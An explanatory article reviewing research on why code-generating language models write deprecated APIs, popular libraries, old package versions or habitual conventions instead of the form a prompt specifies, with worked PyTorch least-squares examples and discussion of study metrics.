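# When code-generating AI models write the familiar API or convention instead of the one specified

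## What the failure is and how it can be recognised

Large language models learn from very large collections of text, including public source code, to predict how a text continues. When programmers use them to write or change software, the models sometimes write a more common form of code than the one the prompt or the project requires. A model may call a function that the maintainers have withdrawn or one that fits another release, or it may follow a programming language's usual convention when the prompt specifies a different one. The *specified form* is the call, version, convention or definition that the prompt or the project requires. The *default form* is whatever the model writes when the prompt leaves the choice open. The failure occurs when the two differ and the model writes the default form.

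Some of this code crashes immediately, which makes the failure visible, but some runs and gives a wrong result. Diagnosing the fault is hard because different causes can produce the same line of code, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

### Libraries, versions and deprecation

A *library* is ready-made code that other programs use. PyTorch, for instance, gives Python programs the matrix arithmetic that machine learning relies on. A program uses a library through its *API* (application programming interface), which consists of the library's functions, their parameters and their return values. *PEP 387* (Peterson, 2009), Python's compatibility policy, counts as part of the API not only names but also the position and expected types of arguments, the return value, and the errors a function raises. A change to any of these can break older programs.

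Maintainers still make such changes and publish them in numbered *versions*. To avoid breaking existing programs, they usually *deprecate* an interface before removing it: they advise against using it, name a replacement and leave the old interface working for a while. Python's policy requires a warning in at least two yearly releases before removal and prefers a wait of five years. It also allows a "soft" deprecation, which appears in the documentation but triggers no warning and sets no removal date. Timetables vary between libraries.

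PyTorch has deprecated its least-squares function twice. Given matrices A and B, the function finds the X for which AX is closest to B, as in fitting a line to scattered points. In version 1.2 (August 2019), the maintainers deprecated the original name, `torch.gels`, in favour of `torch.lstsq`. The change, *Rename gels to lstsq (#23460)*, kept the old name as an alias with a warning, and the *torch 1.3.0* release notes list the alias's removal. In version 1.9 (June 2021), the maintainers deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. The example comes from *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how often models write deprecated calls.

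The change of 2021 went further than a new name. According to the notice on the page for PyTorch's *torch.lstsq*, the new function takes its arguments in reverse order and returns different information alongside the solution. The old line

`X = torch.lstsq(B, A).solution[:A.size(1)]`

becomes

`X = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution`

Wang and colleagues describe the move as one that left the parameters and the pattern of use unchanged, but PyTorch's notice contradicts this, because the argument order was reversed. A program that still calls `torch.lstsq` in a recent version stops with an error. In PyTorch's *_linalg_utils.py*, from version 2.6.0, the old function is only a stub that raises an error, and the message includes the replacement line. A program that uses the new name with the old argument order gets no such message. Let A be the column (1, 2) and B the column (2, 4). The correct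 call returns X = 2, since twice A is B. The swapped call, `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)`, solves BX = A instead and returns 0.5. The shapes documented on PyTorch's *torch.linalg.lstsq* page allow the swapped call, because the two matrices need only have the same number of rows. If the matrices had different widths, the answer would have the wrong shape and a later step might crash. Here both have one column, so the answer has the right shape and the mistake causes no crash. Wrong code that runs without an error and passes the available tests is a *silent failure*.

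### How a model comes to write an old call

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Each new token depends on the prompt and the tokens already written (Bryn Mawr College lecture slides, 2025). At every step, the model gives each possible token a probability, and a selection rule picks one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token.

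The choice between two functions can therefore hang on very little. Suppose that a model has written `X = torch.` and must go on. If `linalg` comes next, the line is on its way to the current function. If `lstsq` comes next, it is on its way to the removed one, and the arguments that follow will probably follow the old order too. To compare whole names, Wang and colleagues add up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

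log P(name | prompt) = Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | prompt, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the name. Greedy decoding decides one token at a time, so the name with the higher total does not have to win, but the sum is a reasonable measure of which way the model leans.

These probabilities depend on the prompt, including the request, the surrounding code and any documentation, and on *parametric knowledge*, which is what the model learned in training and holds in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Training favours old calls because programmers are slow to replace them and model developers do not filter deprecated calls out of the public code they train on. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated API uses. A function that was standard for years may therefore remain the more probable continuation even if its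 replacement also appeared many times in the training data.

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Coverage can thin out before that date, too. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, publishes two dates for each model: the end of the training data, and an earlier or equal "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 these are July 2025 and January 2025. A library change made between those dates may appear only a few times in the training data, alongside years of examples of the older form. But `torch.linalg.lstsq` replaced `torch.lstsq` in 2021, so if a model of that generation still writes the older form, its cutoff cannot explain the mistake.

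### Three situations behind one wrong line

Suppose that a model writes `torch.lstsq(B, A)` for a programmer who has PyTorch 2.6.0 installed, and the program stops with an error.

Perhaps the programmer asked for a least-squares solution without specifying a version, and the model wrote its default form. The code is useless to this programmer, but it shows only the model's preference, because the model didn't go against any instruction.

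The model may write an old call because it has not learned the specified form well enough to reproduce it. For example, the prompt may specify PyTorch 2.6.0 when the training data ends before June 2021 or contains too few examples of the new function.

In another case, the model has learned the specified form, or has it in the prompt, but writes the default form anyway. For example, a programmer pastes the deprecation notice above the request and still gets `torch.lstsq(B, A)` back. This is the only case in which familiarity overrides the instruction. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context-memory conflict" for the underlying clash between what a prompt supplies and what a model has stored.

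Nobody can simply read a function name off a model's weights, so whether the model knows the specified form has to be tested through its output. A workable test is whether it produces the form correctly under some other prompt, for instance when asked what replaced `torch.lstsq`. But a model may name the replacement without having learned the order of its arguments, so a correct call is stronger evidence of knowledge than a correct answer to that question.

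In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) give a procedure for making this distinction. They first give the model a programming problem alone and treat its answer as its parametric knowledge. They then use a template to write a statement that contradicts the answer, for example that a function the model used is deprecated and should be replaced with another. They give the model the problem again with this statement. They class the new answer as "parametric" if it contains only the original function, "conflicting" if it contains only the replacement, and "other" if it contains both or neither. These labels don't indicate whether the code is correct.

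The procedure lets the researchers observe each model's default form on each problem instead of assuming it. Its weakness is that the statements in the template are made up. A model that keeps using a sound Python function after the prompt falsely calls it obsolete has ignored the prompt, but it has not made the mistake that worries a programmer with a new library version. Ashik and colleagues avoid this problem by using real changes, all from library versions released after December 2023, a date they chose because it falls after the training cutoffs of most widely used models.

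### What each explanation predicts

A researcher cannot tell these cases apart from the wrong line alone. To separate them, the researcher has to change the prompt and see which errors remain.

If the error comes from missing knowledge, documentation should fix it. Given the signature of `torch.linalg.lstsq` and a worked example, the model should write correct calls to it about as often as it does for familiar functions.

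With overriding, errors should persist even when the model has the documentation, and they should match the familiar form, such as `torch.lstsq` or the new name with the old argument order. Both signs are needed to identify overriding. A model that reads the notice and then invents a function that no version of PyTorch contained has failed to follow the documentation, but it has not fallen back on a familiar API.

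The model may also fail because the task is hard. If so, its errors should be of many kinds (forgotten steps, wrong types, invented parameters, faulty logic), with no bias towards the familiar form. It should also fail about as often on equally hard tasks where the familiar form is correct.

Mixed results are likely and hard to interpret. If documentation removes half of the errors, missing knowledge may have caused that half, or the documentation may have outweighed a weak pull towards the familiar form. A fall in errors therefore does not rule out overriding. The remaining errors do not prove it either, because a model can misread long documentation. Matches with the familiar form also need to be compared with the number expected from guessing. PyTorch has only a few ways to solve a least-squares problem, so a model that was guessing would sometimes write `torch.lstsq`. Newly added functions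 are a useful comparison because they have no direct predecessor. If a model fails with them as often as with functions that replaced an older one, and the tasks are otherwise alike, the pull of the older function cannot explain much of the failure.

### How studies score the code

The easiest way to score generated code is to compare it with a reference answer as text. *Exact match* requires the two to be identical, while *edit similarity* gives a higher score the fewer characters differ. If the reference is `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)`, exact match rejects `lstsq(A, B)` even in a file that has imported the function under its short name, where the two calls are the same. Edit similarity gives a high score to `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)`, which differs from the reference in only two of 24 characters, although in the example above the reference returns 2 and the swapped call returns 0.5.

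Running the code against tests avoids both problems, because any solution that behaves correctly passes. Results are usually summarised as *pass@1*, the share of problems that a model solves on its first attempt. But they depend on the library version in the test environment. If a deprecated function still works there, code that calls it can pass every test, perhaps with a warning that nobody sees. By default, Python ignores its standard deprecation warnings unless code in the main script triggers them. *PEP 565*, a Python Enhancement Proposal, confirms that they stay hidden for packaged code. Python's `unittest` runner does display them. Tests also cover only some inputs, and a test in which A and B are equal would pass with the arguments in either order. Pass@1 alone cannot separate overriding from general difficulty, because an obsolete function and an arithmetic slip lower it by the same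 amount.

Bae and colleagues had to adapt this method because the functions that their prompts declare deprecated still work. For answers that appear to comply, they alter the code before testing so that any use of the "deprecated" function causes an error. Where the prompt names a replacement, they also change each call to the replacement back into a call to the original function, then check whether the program solves the problem.

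A more direct approach is to inspect which API the code calls. Searching for the name is not enough, since Python lets programmers rename what they import: after `import pandas as pd`, the call `pd.DataFrame` means `pandas.DataFrame`. Wang and colleagues trace import statements and assignments to recover the full name of each function, and then label a completion as deprecated, replacing or other. From the counts D and R of the deprecated and replacing completions, among N in all, they compute

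API usage plausibility = (D + R) / N

deprecated usage rate = D / (D + R)

The deprecated usage rate is easy to misread because it leaves out completions that use neither the deprecated function nor its replacement. If 100 completions contained 10 deprecated calls, 10 replacements and 80 other answers, the rate would be 50%, although only 10 of the 100 used a deprecated function.

Inspecting the code shows whether the model used the familiar API instead of the specified one, which text comparison and test results do not reliably show. But it does not establish that the code works. For example, a check of names alone counts `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A)` as a proper use of the replacement, even though the arguments are in the order used by the old `torch.lstsq`. The label "other" is also very broad, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can include sound alternative solutions.

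Ashik and colleagues inspect the generated code and run it. Their *adoption rate* is the share of answers that at least partly adopt the change described in the prompt, and their *executable rate* is the share of those answers that run in the target version of the library. They then sort the failures, counting answers that return to the old API separately from those that omit the required function or invent one. This sorting gives the most direct evidence of whether familiarity caused a failure. Code could still satisfy both measures and be wrong, for example if it swaps the arguments in a call.

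## What models choose when the prompt leaves the choice open

A familiar call in a model's answer is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model writes that call when the prompt leaves the choice open. Researchers have measured this baseline for libraries, programming languages, individual function calls and version numbers.

### Libraries and programming languages

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models, the newest from late 2024. They took their tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems with reference solutions, and dropped any task whose description named a library that its solution used. Each model answered each of the remaining 525 tasks three times.

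Every model used the same three libraries most: NumPy (numerical arrays), pandas (tables of data) and Matplotlib (charts). This is partly to be expected, because the benchmark leans towards computation and plotting. But NumPy also appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. That count pools all eight models, with 24 answers per task, so it overstates how often any one model did this. Individual models used NumPy on between 76 (DeepSeek-LLM) and 165 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of those tasks.

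The prompt encouraged this by instructing the models to "use at least one external library". One task asks for lists of random integers and the mean of each list. Python can do that without an outside library, but the instruction required one, and NumPy is an obvious choice. Twist and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two of the models with looser instructions, and then with none. The same few libraries still dominated. Use fell clearly only when the prompt told the models to keep to Python's standard library unless strictly necessary, and the outside libraries that remained came from the same familiar set. The wording thus affected how often these models used an outside library much more than which one they used.

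Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, which the researchers also interpret as a lack of diversity. This is weak evidence, because the reference solutions to the same tasks use only 34.

In an open-ended test, the researchers asked each model 100 times for the initial code of a web server. Overall, 88% of the answers used Flask, a library from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, an alternative from 2018. The models differed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI more often than Flask (48% against 39%). FastAPI had been gaining stars faster than Flask on GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's public code, but stars measure attention and do not show that FastAPI would have made a better server.

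To test the choice of programming language, the researchers chose five projects for which they considered Python a poor fit, such as a low-latency trading platform and a web server for many simultaneous requests. Python was still the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and JavaScript led in eight. No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety, in any answer.

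They then asked each model to rank the best languages for the same projects. For the web server, GPT-4o-mini put Go and Rust at the top and Python seventh or eighth. When it wrote the server, it used JavaScript in 73% of its answers, Python in 28% and Go in 2%. The language a model ranked first was the one it used most in only seven of the 40 combinations of model and project.

The comparison for libraries is less convincing. Twist and colleagues measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), and found a statistically significant correlation in nine of 40 cases, none of them for the database project. Yet all eight models recommended SQLAlchemy first for that project and used it in at least 99% of their answers. The statistic compares whole rankings, including libraries that a model lists but never uses, so it can miss agreement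 on the top choice.

The mismatch on languages shows that a model can name a suitable language and then write in another, but not that it could have written the recommended one well. Naming Rust takes much less knowledge than writing a working server in it, and a model may produce better code in the language most common in its training data.

These models are now old. The nearest thing to a later check is Ong and Vikati's *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (2026). They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on real projects 2,430 times with three models and never named a tool in the prompt. The most common choice was custom code, which appeared in 12 of 20 categories. When asked to add feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off), the agent built its own system instead of recommending LaunchDarkly, a commercial service. The tasks differ too much for this to be a replication,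 but the result is a reason not to assume that newer systems share the older models' preference for well-known packages. Twist and colleagues also mention early signs that agents in established projects use a wider range of libraries.

A model's defaults can also override a choice already made. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes swapped the cloud services in existing code for others when users had not asked for a change.

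### Deprecated calls in half-written code

Wang and colleagues examined a narrower choice, between a deprecated function and its replacement. They collected 145 such pairs from eight Python libraries, then searched public code and found 9,022 functions that contained a deprecated call ("outdated" functions) and 19,103 that contained a replacement ("updated" functions). They cut each function off just before the line with the call and asked seven models, the largest of which was GPT-3.5, to write the next line.

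These prompts didn't specify the old call or the new one, but the surrounding code could hint at which to use. In one updated function, a line above the gap checks that the installed PyTorch is at least version 1.9.0, the release that introduced the new call.

The deprecated usage rate ranged from 25% to 37%. This rate counts only completions that used either call, which were 9% to 23% of the total. Multiplying the two figures for each model shows that 3% to 8% of all completions used a deprecated call.

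The rate also depends on the mix of prompts, because the code above the gap had a very large effect:

| Prompts taken from | Deprecated usage rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Outdated functions | 70% to 90% |
| Updated functions | 9% to 18% |
| Both together | 25% to 37% |

When a model used either call, it usually wrote the one the human author had written. About a third of the prompts came from outdated functions. If half had, GPT-3.5's combined rate would have been about 49% instead of 37%, even with no change in the model's behavior.

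Token probabilities show the same pattern. In the six models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the deprecated name was on average more probable than its replacement after outdated code and less probable after updated code. These models did not favor old calls in every context.

A deprecated completion that follows outdated code is hard to call wrong, because the project may use an old version of the library that lacks the replacement. The 9% to 18% rate of deprecated completions after updated code is a better estimate of unwanted old calls, because the original version of each of those functions used the replacement.

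Across three sizes of CodeGen, a family of code models, the combined rate of choosing the outdated function rose from 25% in the smallest model to 34% in the largest. The rate rose from 9% to 11% after updated code and from 78% to 90% after outdated code. Larger models also filled the gap with one of the two functions more often, and this increase was greatest after outdated code. Much of the apparent worsening with size therefore comes from larger models matching old code more closely.

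Wang and colleagues tried two fixes on the updated functions where a model had written the deprecated call. The first, ReplaceAPI, deletes the old name and everything after it, inserts the new name and lets the model write the rest of the line. The second, InsertPrompt, adds a comment with an instruction to use the replacement, then has the model write the line again.

ReplaceAPI left the right function in place in 85% to 100% of cases across the six models on which the researchers could use it. The method nearly guarantees this, because the program writes the function's name itself. The model can still make the result wrong by adding to the name. After the program inserted `tf.saved_model.load`, one CodeGen model continued with `_meta_graph_def(...)`, which produced the name of a different, incorrect function.

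InsertPrompt is more informative because the model still has to write the new name. It worked in 26% of cases for the smallest CodeGen model, 96% for CodeLlama-7b and 97% for GPT-3.5, so a single comment was usually enough to override the better models' default. But only 21% of GPT-3.5's corrected lines exactly matched the original, compared with 43% of CodeLlama's. The share of lines that work is unknown, because exact match rejects some correct alternatives and the researchers did not run the code. They suggest that GPT-3.5 can follow the comment but has difficulty using the new function correctly because it was not fine-tuned specifically on Python code.

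### Version numbers

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied which library versions models choose. They tested ten models dating from April 2025 to March 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also built PinTrace, a set of 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow that covers 267 libraries.

In one prompt, they asked for a comment with a version number beside each imported library. In the other, they asked for a `requirements.txt` file, where Python projects list the libraries they need, with a version number for each. Both prompts let the model choose the version numbers.

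The models gave a version for 27% to 95% of library uses with the comment prompt and for 6% to 59% with the file prompt. GPT-5.4 fell from 95% to 6%. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the format, since a requirements file is valid without version numbers. Many such files list library names without versions, so the models may have followed that familiar convention instead of the instruction, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

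The models chose versions with a median release date 9 to 31 months before their knowledge cutoffs, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, the gap was about 16 months. The 9- and 31-month figures are uncertain because the researchers inferred those two models' cutoffs by asking the models. Even a model that always chose the latest release would show some gap, because that release may already be months old at the cutoff.

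The models often chose the same release of a library. Of the versions given for `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, 75% were 2.31.0, although more than 50 versions exist. For NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3. In about 11% of library uses, the version did not match any published release. For example, several models followed the usual three-part pattern and wrote `opencv-python==4.8.0`, but that package uses four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74.

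With the comment prompt, 37% to 56% of tasks included at least one library version with a publicly recorded security vulnerability. These figures overstate the effect of the models' own choices, because the researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability and assumed the latest release as of February 2026 when a model gave no version. The most frequent vulnerable version was 6.0.1 of the web framework Django, which appeared 400 times across all ten models. Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the stated cutoffs of nine of the models, so the researchers' assumption probably accounts for most of that count.

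GPT-5.4's results allow a rough separation of the two effects. With the file prompt, the model left out nearly all version numbers, so the researchers mostly tested the latest releases, and 28% of tasks were exposed to a known vulnerability. With the comment prompt, it chose nearly all the versions itself, and 46% were exposed. The code also differed between the prompts, but the 18-point gap suggests that the model's choices added substantially to the risk.

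Old library versions also caused installation failures. Some need `distutils`, a module that Python removed in version 3.12. In a further test on BigCodeBench, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers installed and passed an automatic check of their library calls under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under Python 3.12, because the library versions suited the Python of a few years earlier. To check whether the version or the code was at fault, the researchers left the code unchanged and tried neighbouring releases of the same library. This removed the installation error in 17% to 55% of the cases they tested, depending on the model.

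Telling the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities lowered the share of exposed tasks by at most about two percentage points, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share rose from 51% to 55%. When the researchers instead supplied a suitable version for each library, the share dropped to between 11% and 28%. The models' failure to follow the instruction is not good evidence that they overrode it, because following it requires knowing which versions are vulnerable. Most of the vulnerabilities were public before the models' training cutoffs, but the models may not have learned which versions they affected.

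### When the familiar choice is reasonable

A popular default is often a good answer to an open request. Twist and colleagues point out that established libraries have active maintainers and that code that uses them is more likely to run. Someone who asks for a web server and gets one written with Flask has a well-documented program that many other programmers can maintain. An older release can also be sensible because other packages have had time to support it.

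In the tests of libraries, languages and deprecated calls, the prompts did not tell the models to use anything other than what they chose, so the models did not violate an instruction. A requirement such as low latency makes Python harder to justify but leaves the choice of language open. The vulnerable and uninstallable versions in PinTrace show that a default can cause problems. They do not show that the models would have failed to use a better version if the prompt had named one, and supplying versions did help.

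### How far frequency explains the default

The usual explanation for these defaults, as for the old calls in the previous section, is that models favor the form that appears more often in the training data. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the age of the chosen versions to the same cause, since a release that has been out for years appears in far more documentation and project files than one published shortly before the cutoff.

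Simple counts do not always support this explanation. In the public code that the deprecated-call study searched, functions with the replacement outnumbered those with the old call by about two to one. If total counts determined the default, models should usually have written the new call. The table below shows Wang and colleagues' counts for each library and the old call's share, calculated from those counts. "Context similarity" measures how many variable and function names the outdated and updated functions have in common, where 1 means all of them.

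| Library | Old call | New call | Old share | Deprecated usage rate | Context similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 245 | 1,458 | 14% | 30–50% | 0.09 |
| NumPy | 567 | 2,988 | 16% | under 20% | 0.06 |
| TensorFlow | 1,491 | 4,830 | 24% | under 25% | 0.08 |
| seaborn | 904 | 1,329 | 40% | 20–60% | 0.05 |
| PyTorch | 4,726 | 6,406 | 42% | 50–70% | 0.13 |
| scikit-learn | 985 | 1,197 | 45% | under 20% | 0.06 |
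| pandas | 69 | 69 | 50% | 30–80% | 0.19 |
| Transformers | 100 | 63 | 61% | 40–100% | 0.67 |

PyTorch and scikit-learn have nearly the same share of old calls, but models wrote deprecated PyTorch functions far more often. SciPy has the smallest share, yet its rate of deprecated use is still fairly high. Even where the two columns agree, they are weak evidence, because the researchers built their prompts from these same functions. A library with more outdated functions therefore had more outdated prompts, which would raise its rate regardless of what the models had learned.

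Wang and colleagues put more weight on context. If old and new calls appear in similar code, the lines above the gap give the model little help in choosing between them. This explanation fits the difference between PyTorch and scikit-learn, but not seaborn, which has the lowest similarity and a rate of up to 60%. Eight libraries are too few to settle the question. The researchers also could not inspect all of the training data, so they used the counts as a stand-in.

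The models' preference for Python is similarly hard to explain. Twist and colleagues note that Python became the leading language on GitHub by number of contributors only in 2024, so models trained on an even sample of GitHub's code should choose languages more evenly. They suspect that model developers favour Python when selecting training data or in the later stages of training.

Other studies link popularity to correctness. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) reports a strong correlation between an API's frequency and how often models call it validly. *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) includes one comparison in which the APIs in error-free code were on average nearly twice as popular as those in faulty code, but the groups overlapped enough for the effect to count as small. *The Matthew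 Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) finds that assistants perform better with popular languages and frameworks, but does not establish how much of this comes from the assistants and how much from advantages that popular technologies already had.

These results help explain why models make more mistakes with rare APIs. They are weaker evidence of which form a model will use when it can write both correctly. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on data that differ only in the ratio of old calls to new ones. The studies above compare existing models, which differ in many other ways.

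A made-up example shows how a strong default could survive a clear request. Suppose that a model favours the old call over the new one by 50 to 1, and that a version label in the prompt shifts these odds towards the new call by a factor of k. The odds become 50/k to 1, so the chance of the old call is

P(old) = 50 / (50 + k)

| Shift from the label (k) | Chance of the old call |
|---|---|
| 1 (no label) | 98% |
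| 10 | 83% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 200 | 20% |

Even when the label shifts the odds tenfold, which is a strong effect, the model still writes the old call about five times out of six. So an old call after a version label does not prove that the model ignored the label. These figures assume that the program samples calls according to their probabilities. If it always picked the more probable call, it would write the old one whenever the shift was below fiftyfold and the new one whenever it was above.

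The deprecated-call study gives a rough idea of how large a real shift can be. When GPT-3.5 used either the deprecated call or its replacement, it chose the deprecated one 86% of the time after outdated code and 18% after updated code. The odds went from about 6 to 1 in favour of the deprecated call to about 4.6 to 1 against it, a 28-fold change. The two percentages come from different functions in different contexts, so this change does not measure the effect of a version label. The formula describes only what a model writes, not how the network stores the two calls or decides between them.

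## Writing code under changed rules: swapped names, one-based indexing and altered requirements

A model that writes an old call may lack information about the new one. Some researchers remove this explanation by changing a rule themselves and stating the change in the prompt. The result is a *counterfactual task*, a familiar task with one rule changed so that the usual answer is wrong. Researchers have swapped the names of two functions, made a language's indexing start at one instead of zero, and altered the requirements of a known problem. In each case, the prompt contains all the information the model needs, but the model may still misinterpret or misapply the rule.

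### Swapped function names

Some functions come with Python itself and need no library. Two of them are `len`, which returns the length of a list or a text, and `print`, which displays a value. A program may reassign these names, so the line

`len, print = print, len`

makes each name refer to the other function. Suppose that the next lines ask for a function that prints the length of `x`. The correct code is now `len(print(x))`, and the habitual `print(len(x))` is wrong. Given the list [4, 2, 6], the habitual version displays the list itself, then tries to measure the length of an empty result and stops with an error. Other swaps fail silently. If a program exchanges `min` and `max`, habitual code returns the smallest value where the task asks for the largest.

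Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested whether models take such a line into account. They collected 1,000 functions from public Python projects on GitHub, each with a short description and at least two built-in functions in its code. Each prompt consisted of a line that swaps two of those built-ins, the opening line of the function and its description. As possible continuations, the researchers prepared the original code, which the swap had made wrong, and a correct version with the two names exchanged.

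The models in the main test did not write anything. The researchers calculated how probable each model found the two continuations and counted the more probable one as its choice. They also measured how strong the preference was. The usual measure for a choice between two options is

loss = −ln [ P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(familiar)) ]

A model that assigns equal probability to the familiar code and the correct code has a loss of 0.69. If it assigns the familiar code 20 times the probability of the correct code, the loss is about 3.0, and at 200 times it is about 5.3. The model is wrong in both of these cases, so the loss can keep rising after accuracy has reached zero.

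Every model had zero accuracy on this test, but the models differed in how strongly they preferred the familiar code. Three families showed clear *inverse scaling*, where results get worse as models get larger, with larger models preferring the familiar code more strongly: OPT (from Meta), GPT-3 (from OpenAI) and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The correlation between size and loss, both on logarithmic scales, was 0.94 for OPT and InstructGPT and 0.97 for GPT-3.

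The pattern did not hold for every model family. Results for the CodeGen models were mostly flat, and Google's FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend. OpenAI's Codex improved with size, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues had only two Codex models to compare. The other families also contained few sizes, so the exact strength of each trend is uncertain. The CodeGen models with extra Python training did worse than the versions they came from. This fits an explanation based on familiarity, since the extra training should have helped if the difficulty lay in understanding Python.

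The researchers could not see the probabilities from OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models, so they showed the models both programs in one message and asked which was correct. Anthropic's models chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in less than 4%. Random guessing would be right half the time. The researchers also held a few conversations by hand in which they gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 hints over several turns, but the models still did not produce the correct code.

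The test was harsh. Its familiar option was the original text of a function from a public project with at least 100 stars, so that text may have appeared word for word in some models' training data. A model that had memorised a function would favour the original even if it could handle a swap in new code. The researchers also did not check separately whether the models understood the swap line. Some popular libraries redefine built-in names, but real programs have little reason to swap two of them. The reversed arguments of PyTorch's least-squares function are a more ordinary case of a changed rule that leaves the code looking almost the same.

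All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current systems. The results still show that a model can follow a familiar convention even when the prompt plainly specifies a different one, and that in some families this tendency was stronger in larger models.

### A Python that counts from one

Python numbers list elements from zero, so `lst[0]` is the first element and `lst[1]` the second. Other languages, including MATLAB and R, start from one. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses ThonPy, an invented version of Python that also starts from one. It was one of 11 kinds of counterfactual task in the study, alongside arithmetic in unusual number bases and chess with two kinds of piece swapped.

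The prompt explained the new rule with short examples, such as `(7, 8, 9)[1] == 7`. Lists, tuples (fixed lists) and text are all indexed from one. `range`, the function that supplies the numbers for a loop, also starts at one but still stops before the same upper limit, so `range(4)` gives 1, 2 and 3 in ThonPy instead of Python's 0, 1, 2 and 3.

This small change breaks one of the most common patterns in Python. Take the expression

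`sum(lst[i] for i in range(len(lst)))`

with the list [4, 2, 6, 7]. Python visits positions 0 to 3 and returns 19. ThonPy visits positions 1 to 3, which hold 4, 2 and 6, and returns 12. The program raises no error, because all three positions exist. It has only missed the last element, and a test whose list ends in zero would not reveal the mistake. The correct ThonPy loop uses `range(len(lst) + 1)`. A programmer could also write `sum(lst)`, which uses no positions and works in both languages.

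Wu and colleagues asked four models to solve the 164 problems of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, first in Python and then in ThonPy. For 53 problems, the reference solution fails its tests when ThonPy's rules apply. For the other 111 it still passes, often because the solution does not depend on where counting starts. The researchers report pass@1 for the 53 problems and for the whole set, and from these two figures one can calculate the score on the remaining 111:

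| Model | 53 problems, Python | 53 problems, ThonPy | Other 111, Python | Other 111, ThonPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83% | 41% | 90% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 25% | 76% | 50% |
| Claude 1.3 | 48% | 16% | 57% | 51% |
| PaLM-2 | 29% | 7% | 26% | 27% |

The losses were much larger on problems where the ordinary solution is wrong. Scores for Claude and PaLM-2 barely changed where ordinary Python still works and fell sharply where it does not, which is close to the pattern expected from a model that ignored the new rule. GPT-3.5 lost 26 points even on problems where an ordinary solution would have passed, so it was probably changing its code in response to the rule and introducing errors.

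Readers can't tell from the scores alone how many of the failed programs were ordinary Python. The 53 problems require an adjustment and the other 111 mostly do not, so a model that tried to adjust and made mistakes would also lose more on the 53. A correct ThonPy program also doesn't prove that the model adapted, since code such as `sum(lst)` works under either indexing rule.

At least one of the 53 problems was also unfair. The task is to add the even elements at odd indices, and the example gives 2 as the answer for [4, 2, 6, 7]. That is correct in Python, where the odd indices 1 and 3 hold 2 and 7. In ThonPy those indices hold 4 and 6, so the answer should be 10. The prompt kept the original description and example, so a model that applied the new rule to the word "indices" would have failed. Other problems that mention positions may have the same flaw, so the true scores under ThonPy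 could be somewhat higher.

The researchers also tested the reverse task, asking the models to predict what finished programs would print. They removed the descriptions and gave every function the same uninformative name so that the models could not guess the output from the program's purpose. They scored the models on 113 test cases whose output differs between the two languages. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 predicted 74% of the outputs correctly under Python's rule and 25% under ThonPy's. GPT-3.5 fell from 54% to 11%, and Claude from 36% to 6%.

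To test whether the models had understood the rule, Wu and colleagues added simple expressions to the same prompts. One was `"qrstu"[4]`, which is `t` in ThonPy and `u` in Python. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 answered 91% of these correctly, so it had largely understood the rule that it failed to apply to whole programs. GPT-3.5 answered 26% correctly and Claude 37%, though they scored 94% and 85% on the same expressions under Python's rule. An answer of `u` could mean that the model misread the rule or that it fell back on Python out of habit, so the researchers cannot tell which problem these two models had.

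### The same rule with models from 2025

In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) later tested seven newer models on one-based indexing. They gave the models HumanEval programs and inputs and asked what each program would output if indexing started at one. They mainly wanted to study the stages of such reasoning, so for the last stage, predicting the output, they supplied the correct results of the earlier stages, including which rule had changed.

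They scored the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and wrongly added items. GPT-5 scored 71.5, OpenAI's o4-mini 66.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.4, while Llama 4 Scout had the lowest score, 41.2. The changed programming rule was among GPT-5's harder tasks, as it scored 82.7 on arithmetic in unusual number bases and 88.0 on everyday "what if" questions.

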